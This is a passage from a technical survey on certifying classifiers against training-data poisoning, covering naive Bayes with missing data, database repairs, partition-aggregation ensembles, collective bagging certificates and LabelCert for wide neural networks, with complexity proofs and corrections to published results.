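Candidate 3b is the nearest neighbour whatever the other two examples do, in $2 \times 2 = 4$ worlds. Candidate 1b is nearest in the two worlds that contain both 1b and 3a, and candidate 3a is nearest in the two that contain both 1a and 3a. The remaining candidates are never nearest. The prediction is therefore label 0 in six worlds and label 1 in two. In general, the number of worlds in which a candidate is nearest is the product, over all other examples, of the number of versions that lie farther away. For larger $k$, dynamic programming counts the ways of getting each combination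 of labels among the neighbours.

The multiplication is valid only because each example takes its version independently of the others. Karlaš and colleagues use the counts to decide which missing values a person should fill in first, and stop once the predictions on a validation set are certain.

### Naive Bayes: filling the gaps

A *naive Bayes* classifier estimates how common each label is and how often each feature value occurs with it, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent for a given label. Let $N_l$ be the number of the $n$ training rows with label $l$, and $E_{l,j}$ the number of those that match the test input in feature $j$. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score

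$$\frac{N_l}{n}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{E_{l,j}}{N_l}.$$

Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) certify predictions when some feature values are missing but all labels are known, in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*. If $M_{l,j}$ rows with label $l$ lack feature $j$, the score for $l$ is lowest when all the missing values differ from the test input's. It is highest when they all match, which raises the number of matches from $E_{l,j}$ to $E_{l,j} + M_{l,j}$. The prediction is certain exactly when the predicted label's lowest score is above the highest score of every other label.

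Comparing separate worst cases like this is exact for naive Bayes. The two labels have separate rows, so one completion of the table can contain both the worst values for the predicted label and the best for a rival. For most models the comparison would be sound but too cautious, since one training set might not produce both. The check, like training, takes time proportional to the size of the table. In Bian and colleagues' experiments, it was much faster than training on 100 random completions, which can miss a completion that changes the prediction.

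### Naive Bayes: placing the gaps

Bian and colleagues then let an attacker choose which cells are missing. Starting from a complete table, they ask for the smallest number of cells the attacker must blank out so that the prediction is no longer certain. Because the original table remains one of the possible worlds, this equals the smallest number of cells the attacker must *alter* to change the prediction. It is a minimum attack size, counted in cells instead of training examples.

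For one test input, a greedy algorithm finds the optimal attack. To make a rival label win, the attacker can lower the predicted label's score by removing matches from the feature where that label has the fewest, or raise the rival's score by adding matches to the feature where the rival has the fewest.

Suppose four rows have the predicted label, with two matches in the first feature and three in the second, and five rows have the rival label, with one match and two. The scores are

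$$\frac49\cdot\frac24\cdot\frac34 \approx 0.167 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac59\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac25 \approx 0.044.$$

Removing matches lowers the predicted label's score from 0.167 to 0.083 and then to zero, so altering two cells is enough to change the prediction. Adding matches raises the rival's score to 0.089, 0.133 and then 0.2, which takes three altered cells, so the minimum is two.

The attacker never gains by mixing additions and removals. Each removal lowers the score by the same amount, while each addition helps the attacker at least as much as the one before. If the additions in a mixed plan help more on average than removals, further additions will too, so the attacker should make only additions. Otherwise, removals alone do at least as well. The algorithm therefore tries each method alone against every rival label, in time proportional to $nmd$ for $m$ labels and $d$ features.

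With several test inputs, the problem becomes NP-complete, provided that the data have at least three features. The proof again encodes vertex cover. Here are six test inputs from Bian and colleagues' illustration, with features X, Y and Z:

| Test input | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | unique value |
| 2 | c | b | unique value |
| 3 | c | d | unique value |
| 4 | a | d | unique value |
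| 5 | unique value | d | e |
| 6 | a | unique value | e |

The letters are the vertices of a graph, and each test input is an edge. Among the training rows with the predicted label, each letter occurs once and each unique value occurs 100 times. The other label has the same number of rows, and each value occurs once in them. The predicted label's score is therefore 100 times the other label's at every test input. But changing the only cell that contains "a" reduces the predicted label's score to zero for inputs 1, 4 and 6.

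Altering the cells for a, c and d overturns all six predictions, and these letters form a smallest vertex cover. The attacker can't succeed with fewer changes by altering other cells, because two changes could at most quadruple the other label's score and reduce a count of 100 to 98, which is far too little.

The general proof starts from graphs in which every vertex has exactly $d$ neighbours. Apart from complete graphs, one can quickly colour the vertices of such a graph with $d$ colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Each colour becomes a feature, so an edge's two letters always go in different columns. With only two features, the graph would have to be two-colourable, and vertex cover is easy on such graphs, so the construction doesn't prove hardness in that case. The construction also relies on a zero count making the whole product zero. Many implementations add a small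 constant to every count to prevent this, and the reduction would need changes to cover them.

Having several test inputs makes the problem hard only when the attacker has to choose one set of cells that works against all of them. Once the gaps are in place, one can check each input separately.

### Records that contradict each other

A database can also contain contradictory rows. A *functional dependency*, written $X \to Y$, is a rule that rows with the same values in the columns $X$ must have the same values in the columns $Y$. Under the rule "customer → birth date", two rows that give one customer different birth dates contradict each other. A *repair* removes all contradictions by deleting rows, but deletes no row that could be restored without causing a contradiction. Each repair is a possible world, and Fan and Koutris ask whether a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the same label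 in every one.

They prove that certification takes polynomial time if the rules are equivalent to a set in which, for any two rules, one left-hand side contains the other. For every other set of rules, it is coNP-complete, even with $k = 1$.

The rules "customer → birth date" and "customer, year → income" together form an easy case. Rows for different customers never contradict each other, so the algorithm splits the table by customer. Each customer can have only one birth date, so the algorithm tries each recorded date. For each date, it splits the rows with that date by year and tries each recorded income.

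For a given rival label and distance, the algorithm records the rival's largest possible lead over the predicted label when exactly $i$ of the remaining rows lie within that distance, for each $i$ from 0 to $k$. It keeps the larger lead when comparing alternatives and adds the leads when joining independent parts of the table, using dynamic programming to divide the $k$ places among those parts. If the rival can at least tie with the predicted label when all $k$ places are filled, the prediction isn't certain.

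A table of bookings with the rules "passenger → seat" and "seat → passenger" is a hard case. Neither left-hand side contains the other, and one choice can affect others throughout the table. Giving seat 1 to the first passenger may force the second into seat 2, which displaces the third. A repair is a *maximal matching*, a set of bookings in which no two share a passenger or seat and to which no other booking can be added.

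Fan and Koutris reduce from a version of 3-SAT in which each variable occurs twice as it is and once negated. Bookings have the label 0 or 1, and every 0-booking is closer to the test input than any 1-booking. With $k = 1$, the classifier therefore predicts 1 only if the repair contains no 0-booking at all. The table contains the following bookings:

1. Each clause gets a passenger and a seat, with a 0-booking between them.
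2. Each variable gets three nodes $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and three partners $y_0, y_1, y_2$, with a 1-booking between each $x_i$ and $y_i$. (Here $x_0$, $x_1$ and $y_2$ are seats, and the other three are passengers.)
3. 1-bookings also join $x_0$ and $x_1$ to the passengers of the two clauses that contain the variable, and $x_2$ to the seat of the clause that contains its negation.
4. 0-bookings join $y_2$ to $y_0$ and to $y_1$.

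A repair can leave out a 0-booking only if another booking has taken its passenger or its seat. So a repair can avoid all the 0-bookings only if each clause has a variable that takes its passenger or seat. If $x_2$ does this for the clause with the negation, $y_2$ stays free. Then $y_0$ and $y_1$ must be taken, which uses up $x_0$ and $x_1$. A variable can therefore do this for the clauses that contain it or for the clause that contains its negation, but not both, just as it can't be both true and false.

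So a repair without 0-bookings exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since there is always a repair that keeps the nearest row, which has label 0, the prediction is certain exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The classifier adds almost nothing to this difficulty, since it only looks up the closest row. The hard part is finding a repair that avoids certain rows, and how hard that is depends on what counts as a repair. Fan and Koutris allow any repair to which no deleted row can be restored, however many rows were deleted. The bookings example would be easy if only repairs that delete the fewest rows counted. Standard matching algorithms could then check in polynomial time whether removing the 0-bookings makes the largest possible matching smaller.

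## Voting ensembles: from counting votes to covering problems

A nearest-neighbour prediction is easy to certify because each vote belongs to one training example. A neural network has no such votes, since every training example can affect all of its weights. But one can create votes by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a network on each and letting the networks vote, as the lender did with three piles of loan records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this design to certify deep networks against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples.

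Computing the certificate takes one pass over the votes if the parts are disjoint. The problem becomes NP-hard if the parts overlap, or if one wants to know how many predictions can change at once.

### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part using a hash, a number computed from the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and take the remainder. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes only one part. If the examples were dealt out in order instead, one inserted at the front would push all the later ones into different parts and change every base classifier. Each base classifier must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

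As with nearest neighbours, each insertion or deletion narrows the lead of the predicted label $c$ over a rival $c'$ by at most two. The certified radius is therefore half the lead over the closest rival, rounded down, after subtracting one from the lead if the rival wins ties. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label.

Suppose 25 base classifiers cast 12 votes for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 5 for "bird". If "cat" wins ties against "dog", the lead of four counts as three and the certified radius is one, because switching two votes from "dog" to "cat" makes a 10–10 tie. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is two, because "cat" needs a third switched vote to win 11–9.

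Levine and Feizi count an altered example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may hash differently and land in another part. Label flips are easier to defend against. The hash can ignore the label, so a flip affects only one part. If the attacker only flips labels, the images are also trustworthy, so every base classifier can learn from all of them while using only the labels in its own part.

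For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi certified the correct label against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST's handwritten digits, 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Against label flips, the numbers were over 600 on MNIST, 176 on the traffic signs and over 300 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also adds a trigger pattern to the test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires the trigger to be harmless to a model trained on clean data.

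Once the base classifiers are trained, certifying a prediction takes time proportional to their number. The certificate is this cheap because the unit-cost assumption removes the learner from the problem. There is no inner optimisation to solve, and what remains is additive, because each change captures at most one vote. The drawback is that the radius can be far too small, as it was for Ann. (Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace the assumption with computed costs for neural networks.)

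### Votes on numbers

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, apply the same method to models that predict numbers. Their ensemble has an odd number $T$ of base models and predicts the median of their outputs. To certify that the prediction stays at or below a threshold $\xi$, they count each output as a vote for "at most $\xi$" or "above $\xi$". The median is at most $\xi$ exactly when most of the votes are for "at most $\xi$".

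If five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 5.4, the vote is 4–1 for below the threshold. Changing one prediction leaves at least three below the threshold, so the median stays below it. Changing two can push the median above it. For a range with a lower and an upper limit, one certifies each limit separately and takes the smaller radius.

In their results on about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, splitting the data trades accuracy for robustness. A single model trained on all the data comes within 15% of the true price for 90.4% of test houses. With 25 disjoint parts, 82.3% of predictions are within 15% and certified to stay there after one change to the training data, and 57.4% after eight. No prediction can be certified against more than 12 changes, because an attacker who controls 13 of the 25 votes decides the result. With 251 parts, 37.1% of predictions are certified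 to stay within 15% after 40 changes, but only 63.1% after one, because each model learns from about ten houses.

### Parts that share data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, a method that certifies more without giving each classifier less data. It replaces the $k$ disjoint parts with $kd$ smaller blocks and trains $kd$ base classifiers. Each classifier trains on $d$ blocks, and each block goes to $d$ classifiers, so a classifier still sees about $1/k$ of the data and an example still reaches $1/k$ of the classifiers. With $d=1$, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

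Sharing helps because an attacker who changes an example can't choose which $d$ votes to capture. Some of them may already be votes for the rival, and capturing those gains nothing. A captured vote for $c$ reduces the lead over $c'$ by two, a vote for a third label reduces it by one, and a vote for $c'$ leaves it as it was. A change to block $j$ can therefore reduce the lead by at most

$$e_j = d + (\text{votes for } c \text{ among its } d \text{ classifiers}) - (\text{votes for } c' \text{ among them}).$$

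Suppose classifiers trained on 15 disjoint parts of the data vote 9–6. The lead is three, so the certified radius is one. With $d = 5$ there are 75 classifiers, and the same proportions give 45–30, a lead of 15. If each block's five classifiers also split 3–2, each change reduces the lead by at most six, instead of the worst possible ten. Two changes then leave a lead of at least three, so the radius rises to two.

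Wang and colleagues certify a prediction against $b$ changes if the $b$ largest values of $e_j$ add up to no more than the lead, or the lead minus one if the rival wins ties. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, their method increased the certified share of test images by up to 3.05%, 3.87% and 4.77% compared with using disjoint parts, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. It requires $d$ times as much training.

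Adding up the largest effects is sound, but it isn't exact, because two blocks may reach the same classifiers and the attacker can capture each vote only once. Here is an ensemble of 13 classifiers with an irregular pattern of sharing:

| Block of training data | Base classifiers trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 |
| Seven further blocks | one each of 7 to 13 |

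All 13 classifiers vote for the same label, so the attacker must change seven votes. A and B reach four classifiers each. Summing their effects gives eight, which certifies only one change, but the sum counts the same four classifiers twice. The best pair of blocks, C and D, reaches only six classifiers, so the attacker also needs one of the single-classifier blocks. The minimum attack size is therefore three under the unit-cost assumption, and the radius is two.

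With two labels, the attacker's task is to find the fewest blocks that together reach at least $q$ of the classifiers voting for the winner. This is *partial set cover*, a classic NP-hard problem.

### The covering problem is hard

Hammoudeh and Lowd turn any partial set cover problem into an ensemble, which shows that the covering problems arising from ensembles are not all easy. Describing an attack as a covering problem would not show this on its own, since some covering problems are easy. The version below corrects two small slips in their printed proof.

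Given a collection of sets whose union has $u$ elements, the covering problem is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain at least $q$ elements. Each set becomes a block of training data, and each element becomes a base classifier trained on the blocks whose sets contain it. All $u$ of these classifiers vote for the winner. The ensemble also includes $u+1$ classifiers with no training data, so no attack can change their votes. Of these additional classifiers, $q$ vote for the winner and the other $u+1-q$ vote for the rival.

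The winner has $u+q$ of the $2u+1$ votes. If the attacker captures $q-1$ of them, the winner keeps a majority with $u+1$, but if the attacker captures $q$, the winner has $u$ and loses. The attacker can reach only the classifiers that stand for elements, so the smallest attack uses exactly as many blocks as the smallest partial cover has sets.

Vertex cover is a special case, with edges as the elements and vertices as the sets. A triangle gives three edge classifiers, each trained on the blocks of its two end vertices, and four classifiers without data. With $q = 3$ the vote is 6–1, and the attacker must capture all three edge classifiers. This takes at least two blocks, and two are enough, which matches the size of the triangle's smallest vertex cover.

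Vertex cover is still NP-complete when every vertex has exactly three neighbours, so the problem is hard even if no example reaches more than three classifiers. It is easy if no example reaches more than two and there are only two labels. Each block that reaches two of the winner's classifiers can then be drawn as a line joining them, and the best attack starts with the largest possible set of lines that share no endpoints. Standard matching algorithms find this set quickly. Once the attacker has used these blocks, each further block captures only one more vote.

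The proof allows any pattern of sharing, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for the regular pattern in Finite Aggregation. It also relies on the unit-cost assumption, so it applies to finding the best guarantee obtainable from the votes and the pattern of sharing, not to finding the true radius of the trained ensemble.

### Bounds on the smallest cover

A certificate needs a lower bound on the number of blocks an attack must touch. Besides adding up the largest effects, one can run the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the block that reaches the most new classifiers. The greedy answer is an attack, so by itself it only gives an upper bound. But the greedy algorithm is never worse than the optimum by more than a known factor, and dividing by this factor gives a lower bound. If no block reaches more than $d$ classifiers, the factor is at most

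$$H(d) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1d.$$

In the ensemble of 13, the greedy algorithm picks A (or B) first. Every other block then adds at most one new classifier, so the algorithm needs four blocks. Dividing four by $H(4) \approx 2.08$ gives 1.92, which proves that an attack needs at least two blocks. This bound is no better than the one from the sum of effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide instead by a second factor, which grows roughly like $\ln q$, when it is smaller. They report that the division usually cancels the entire gain from sharing data.

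They get better bounds from an integer program. It has a variable $\omega_j$ for each block, equal to 1 if the attacker changes it, and a variable $\delta_t$ for each classifier $t$ that votes for the winner, equal to 1 if the attacker captures it:

$$\min \sum_j \omega_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t \delta_t \ge q, \qquad \delta_t \le \sum_{j \text{ used by } t} \omega_j, \qquad \omega_j, \delta_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

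Under the second condition, the attacker must change at least one of a classifier's blocks to capture it. The optimal value is the minimum attack size, and the radius is one less. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a proved lower bound on the optimum, which is enough for a sound certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave their solver up to 20 minutes.

Their version of the program has two errors. It requires $q-1$ captured votes instead of $q$, and it returns the optimal value as the radius without subtracting one. These errors cancel out when the parts are disjoint, but may not when models share data. Suppose three models all predict at most $\xi$, and one block trains two of them. Capturing a single model takes one block, so the program returns a radius of one. But one change to the shared block can push two of the three outputs above $\xi$, and the median with them. The true radius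 from the votes is zero, so the certificate is unsound. The returned radius is never off by more than one change, and requiring $q$ votes and subtracting one fixes it. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) repeats the program and the proof without a correction.

On the Ames house prices, sharing data raised the percentage of accurate predictions certified against eight changes from 57.4% to 69.6%, using 425 models instead of 25. The error may have inflated this figure slightly. But Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran a version that accounts for which models withstand any single deletion, and its program uses the right threshold whenever at least one model withstands one. In that version the percentage rose from 57.5% to 70.1%, so most of the gain seems to be real. Sharing data didn't help on the Austin house prices, where 25.3% of predictions withstood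 80 changes with 701 disjoint parts and 24.7% did with shared data.

### Many predictions at once

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, derive collective certificates for ensembles by computing how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. (Bagging is the general name for training the members of an ensemble on different samples of the data.)

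For disjoint parts, an attack amounts to a choice of which base classifiers to capture. Let $a_g$ be 1 if the attacker captures classifier $g$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_x$ be 1 if the prediction for test input $x$ changes. With $G$ classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_G$ and a budget of $r$ insertions and deletions, the program is

$$\max \sum_x y_x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{g=1}^{G} a_g \le r,$$

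where $y_x$ may be 1 only if some rival $c'$ of the predicted label $c$ satisfies

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} a_g\big(\mathbb{1}[f_g(x)=c] + \mathbb{1}[f_g(x)\neq c']\big) \;\ge\; n_c(x) - n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c<c'].$$

Here $n_c(x)$ is the number of votes for $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The left side adds up how much the captured votes can reduce the lead. The right side is the reduction the attacker needs, which is one more than the lead if $c$ has the lower index and so wins ties. Subtracting the maximum from the size of the test set gives the number of predictions certain to survive. If the parts overlap, the program also needs a variable for every training example, and a classifier counts as captured if any of its examples changes.

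Chen and colleagues state that their problem is NP-hard because it can be written as an integer program, and the proof in their appendix consists of writing out that program. This reduction goes in the wrong direction. It shows that the problem is no harder than integer programming, but easy problems can also be written as integer programs, such as finding the largest number in a list.

When the parts overlap, the partial set cover proof already shows that certification is hard for a single test input. When the parts are disjoint, certifying a single prediction is easy, so any difficulty must come from certifying several together. A direct proof that this is hard uses the clique problem from graph theory, which can be described as finding a group of mutual friends.

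The construction starts with a graph that has an even number $G$ of vertices. Each vertex becomes a base classifier, and each edge becomes a test input. There are two labels, and the current prediction wins ties. For each edge, the two classifiers at its ends vote for the losing label, and the other $G-2$ vote for the winning one. The attacker may capture $G/2 - 1$ classifiers.

If the attacker captures neither end of an edge, the losing label gets $2 + (G/2 - 1) = G/2 + 1$ votes, a majority, and the prediction changes. If the attacker captures one of the ends, that capture is wasted, because the classifier was already voting for the losing label. The losing label then has at most $G/2$ votes, which is a tie at best, and the prediction stays. So the predictions that change are exactly the edges between untouched vertices, of which there are $G/2 + 1$. Capturing fewer classifiers changes nothing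 at all. The attacker can therefore change

$$\binom{G/2+1}{2}$$

predictions exactly when the graph has $G/2+1$ vertices that are all joined to one another.

This covers only cliques slightly larger than half the graph, but adding vertices brings any clique problem into this form. If the clique is too small, each new vertex joined to all the others enlarges it by one. If it is too large, adding vertices joined to nothing enlarges the graph but not the clique. The collective problem is therefore NP-hard even for disjoint parts and two labels.

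An example with $G=4$ is a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, plus an edge from 3 to 4. The four test inputs all start with a 2–2 vote, and the attacker may capture one classifier.

| Captured classifier | Predictions that change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3, 3–4 |
| 2 | 1–3, 3–4 |
| 3 | 1–2 |
| 4 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |

Every prediction appears in the table, so pointwise certificates guarantee nothing. But no row contains more than three of the four predictions, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one survives.

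The proof applies only when the number of classifiers grows. With 20 classifiers, there are only about a million sets of them that an attacker could capture, and Chen and colleagues' solver found the exact answer within about 100 seconds on two data sets with two labels. In one of them, the task was to predict whether electricity prices would rise or fall. When the attacker could capture three of 20 classifiers, pointwise certificates left 398 of 10,000 predictions in doubt. The collective certificate showed that at most 274 of them could change at once.

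### Limiting how far one example reaches

In ordinary bagging, each classifier trains on a random sample of the data, so a few examples end up in many samples by chance. Chen and colleagues trained 20 classifiers on a bank's marketing records, each on 5% of the 35,211 training examples. An example appears in one sample on average, but about a dozen examples should appear in six or more. Two of these can together affect more than half of the classifiers, and counting votes then cannot guarantee any prediction. The collective certificate covered 4,449 of 10,000 predictions when the attacker could poison one example (5% of the number of classifiers), and none when the attacker could poison two (10%).

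If no example reaches more than $\Gamma$ classifiers, then $b$ examples reach at most $b\Gamma$, so an attacker needs more than $G/(2\Gamma)$ of them to capture over half. (Chen and colleagues print this bound as $N/(2\Gamma)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, but the size of the training set plays no role in it.)

Their *hash bagging* keeps $\Gamma$ small by assigning examples to classifiers with hash functions instead of random sampling. If each classifier should see 5% of the data, a hash function divides the data into 20 disjoint parts, one per classifier. A second hash function divides the same data differently for 20 more classifiers. Each example reaches exactly one classifier per hash function. Deep Partition Aggregation is the same design with only one hash function. Using several lets the owner choose the number of classifiers and the size of their samples independently.

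On the bank data, hash bagging with 20 classifiers raised the two figures from 4,449 and zero to 9,718 and 9,209. Doubling the classifiers to 40 hardly helped, because each insertion could affect two classifiers instead of one. At the 5% budget, the certificate covered 9,762 predictions.

Hash bagging also makes the integer program much smaller. The attacker now chooses among sets of classifiers instead of sets of training examples, which reduces the number of possibilities from $2^N$ to $2^G$. The certificate stays just as tight if the attacker can craft an inserted example that falls into any chosen part under each hash function.

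### Splitting the test set

The solver could not handle image data sets with ten labels, even with hash bagging. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the test inputs into groups, solved the program for each group and added up the results. The total is a valid upper limit on the damage, because an attack on the whole test set can't change more predictions in a group than the worst attack on that group alone. The total may overstate the damage, since the worst attack on each group may capture different classifiers. With one test input per group, the method reduces to the pointwise certificates.

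Given unlimited time, larger groups can only help. Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per breakable prediction, meaning one that the attacker might overturn on its own. These are the numbers of CIFAR-10 predictions, out of 10,000, that they certified with 50 classifiers:

| Budget, as a share of the classifiers | Pointwise | Collective, whole test set | Collective, split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
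| 5% | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 |
| 15% | 6,067 | 6,204 | 6,686 |
| 25% | 4,229 | 4,290 | 4,826 |

Splitting the test set into groups gives better certificates here because the solver doesn't finish on the whole set. When it stops early, the only number that is valid as a certificate is its dual bound, a proved limit on how many predictions any attack could change. At the 5% budget, that limit was 1,607 for the whole test set. Combining the limits for the groups gave 1,306, so the whole-set limit was at least 301 too high. The solver reaches or nearly reaches the optimum on small groups, which tightens the overall limit by more than the precision lost through splitting.

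More solving time helps little, because the number of certified predictions grows only with the logarithm of that time. The groups can also be too large. In trials with random groups of breakable CIFAR-10 predictions at the 5% budget, the solver certified 15.3% of the predictions in groups of 50, 17.6% in groups of 75 and only 8.2% in groups of 200. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, splitting slightly reduced the number of certified predictions at the same budget, from 9,726 to 9,666. Only 424 predictions were breakable in that case, so the solver could do more with the whole problem.

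At the smallest budget, trying every set of classifiers the attacker could capture gives an exact answer quickly, so NP-hardness doesn't explain why the solver struggled there. Five percent of 50 classifiers is two or three, so there are at most 19,600 sets. Checking each set against the 1,779 breakable CIFAR-10 predictions takes about 35 million vote counts, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. At 25%, the attacker captures 12 classifiers and there are about 121 billion sets, so trying them all is no longer practical.

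## Kernel models and very wide neural networks: from NP-hard to a sort

Counting votes assumes that one flipped label could change any base classifier's vote, because the number of flips actually needed is too hard to measure for most neural networks. It can be measured for networks with extremely wide layers, which train like a simpler model called a kernel machine. Whether a kernel machine is hard to certify exactly depends on the loss function and the strength of the regularisation. In the easy cases, sorting is enough, and an ensemble can then use the measured number of flips for each classifier instead of assuming that one is enough.

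### Support vector machines

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Write $Q_{ij}$ for its value on training inputs $i$ and $j$, and $Q_{ti}$ for its value on the test input $t$ and training input $i$. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, a kernel model gives the test input the score

$$f(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

and predicts the score's sign. Each example pulls similar inputs towards its own label, with a strength set by its weight $\alpha_i$.

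A *support vector machine* (SVM) chooses the weights by minimising the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y_i f(i))$, summed over the training examples, plus a penalty on large models. An example's loss is zero once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. A constant $C$ sets the balance, and a small $C$ means a heavy penalty. In its *dual form*, without a bias, the SVM solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac12\sum_{i,j} y_iy_j\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij} - \sum_i\alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

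The derivative of this objective with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $y_if(i) - 1$. So in the solution, an example has the maximum weight $C$ if $y_if(i)$ is below 1, has weight zero if it is above 1, and can have a weight in between only if it is exactly 1.

### Wide networks as kernel models

When gradient descent takes a small step to improve a network's output on training example $i$, its output on every other input changes too. The change at a test input $t$ is proportional to the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs at $t$ and $i$ with respect to its parameters. This inner product is the *neural tangent kernel*. In an ordinary network it changes as the parameters change, so it isn't a fixed measure of similarity.

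*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as a network's layers get wider, its tangent kernel approaches a fixed limit that stays constant during training. Training an infinitely wide network with squared error therefore produces a kernel regression. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with the SVM's loss instead produces an SVM with the tangent kernel.

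The limiting kernel depends on the features and the network's architecture but not on the labels. An attacker who only flips labels can't alter it, so the certifier can compute it once from the clean data.

### LabelCert

The first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks was LabelCert, from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. It starts from a bilevel program in which the attacker flips up to $k$ labels and training then sets the SVM's weights. The inner problem is convex, so the weights are optimal exactly when they satisfy the rule above, which gives a point weight $C$ if its margin is below 1, zero if it is above 1, and anything from zero to $C$ if it is exactly 1. LabelCert replaces the inner problem with these conditions, which leaves a single optimisation over labels and weights.

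Two obstacles remain before a standard solver can handle it. The conditions are either-or statements, which LabelCert expresses with two yes-or-no variables per training example. They also contain products, such as the poisoned label $\tilde y_i$ times the weight $\alpha_i$. Because $\tilde y_i$ can only be +1 or −1, four linear inequalities are enough to force a new variable $z_i$ to equal this product:

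$$z_i \le \alpha_i, \quad -z_i \le \alpha_i, \quad \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde y_i), \quad \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

These constraints force $z_i = \alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = 1$ and $z_i = -\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = -1$. The same method handles products of two labels and a weight. This gives a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training example, one of them for the label. The prediction is safe exactly when the worst score the attacker can reach has the same sign as the original score.

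Each of these steps is exact. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had earlier used the same approach against attackers who change features. Those changes alter the kernel, which creates products of two continuous variables. Linear constraints can't express these products exactly, so that certificate is sound but not exact.

Several sets of weights may be optimal for the same labels, but they all give the test input the same score. LabelCert therefore avoids the need for a rule to choose among equally good models, which was a difficulty for exactly trained networks in general.

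Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using their features and links. One data set was Citeseer, a citation network of papers in six subjects, with 20 labelled papers per subject. A standard graph network classified 66% of test papers correctly. After the worst single flip among the 120 labels, only 10.7% were still certain to be classified correctly, and after two flips none were. For a simpler design without the nonlinear activation, the figures were 35.3% after one flip and 9.3% after two.

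The collective version adds one yes-or-no variable per test input and maximises the number of predictions that change at once. These are the averages for the standard graph network on a two-class citation network with 20 labels and 50 test papers:

| Flipped labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions certain to survive | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

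With four flips, the attacker can overturn any one prediction, so the pointwise certificates guarantee nothing. But no single choice of four flips overturns more than 56.4% of the predictions on average. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other data sets and leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that a few flips can make the model predict the same class everywhere, which overturns about half of the predictions. Overturning more would require reversing both classes, which would take many more flips.

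The pointwise certificates for two classes took seconds to minutes each. The collective ones took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training points.

### Is the problem really hard?

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe the computation as NP-hard, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues repeat this. Both justify it by noting that mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general. As with the collective certificates for bagging, writing a problem as an integer program doesn't show that the problem is hard, and neither work contains a reduction.

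A reduction does exist, however, again from vertex cover. Take a graph in which every vertex has three neighbours, set $C = 1$, and choose a small positive number $q$, at most 0.1. The training set has three kinds of examples:

- Each vertex becomes an example labelled −1, with a kernel value of ½ with itself.
- Each edge becomes an example labelled −1, with a kernel value of 1 with itself and $q$ with each of its two vertices.
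- Many filler examples have the label +1 and a kernel value of ½ with themselves.

The test input has a kernel value of 1 with every edge example and a tiny value $\beta$ with every filler. All other kernel values between different inputs are zero. (This is a valid kernel if the test input's value with itself is large enough.)

Vertex and filler examples always get the maximum weight of 1, because their scores always stay below 1 in absolute value. An edge example gets a weight of only $1-2q$ if both its vertices still have the label −1, because they already push its score towards −1. If the attacker flips either vertex, or both, the edge example gets the full weight of 1. Edge examples pull the test input towards −1, so the attacker wants them all at full weight, which requires flipping a vertex cover.

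Choose $\beta$ so that the fillers' pulls add up to the number of edges minus $q$. If $U$ edges have no flipped vertex, the test score is then

$$2qU - q,$$

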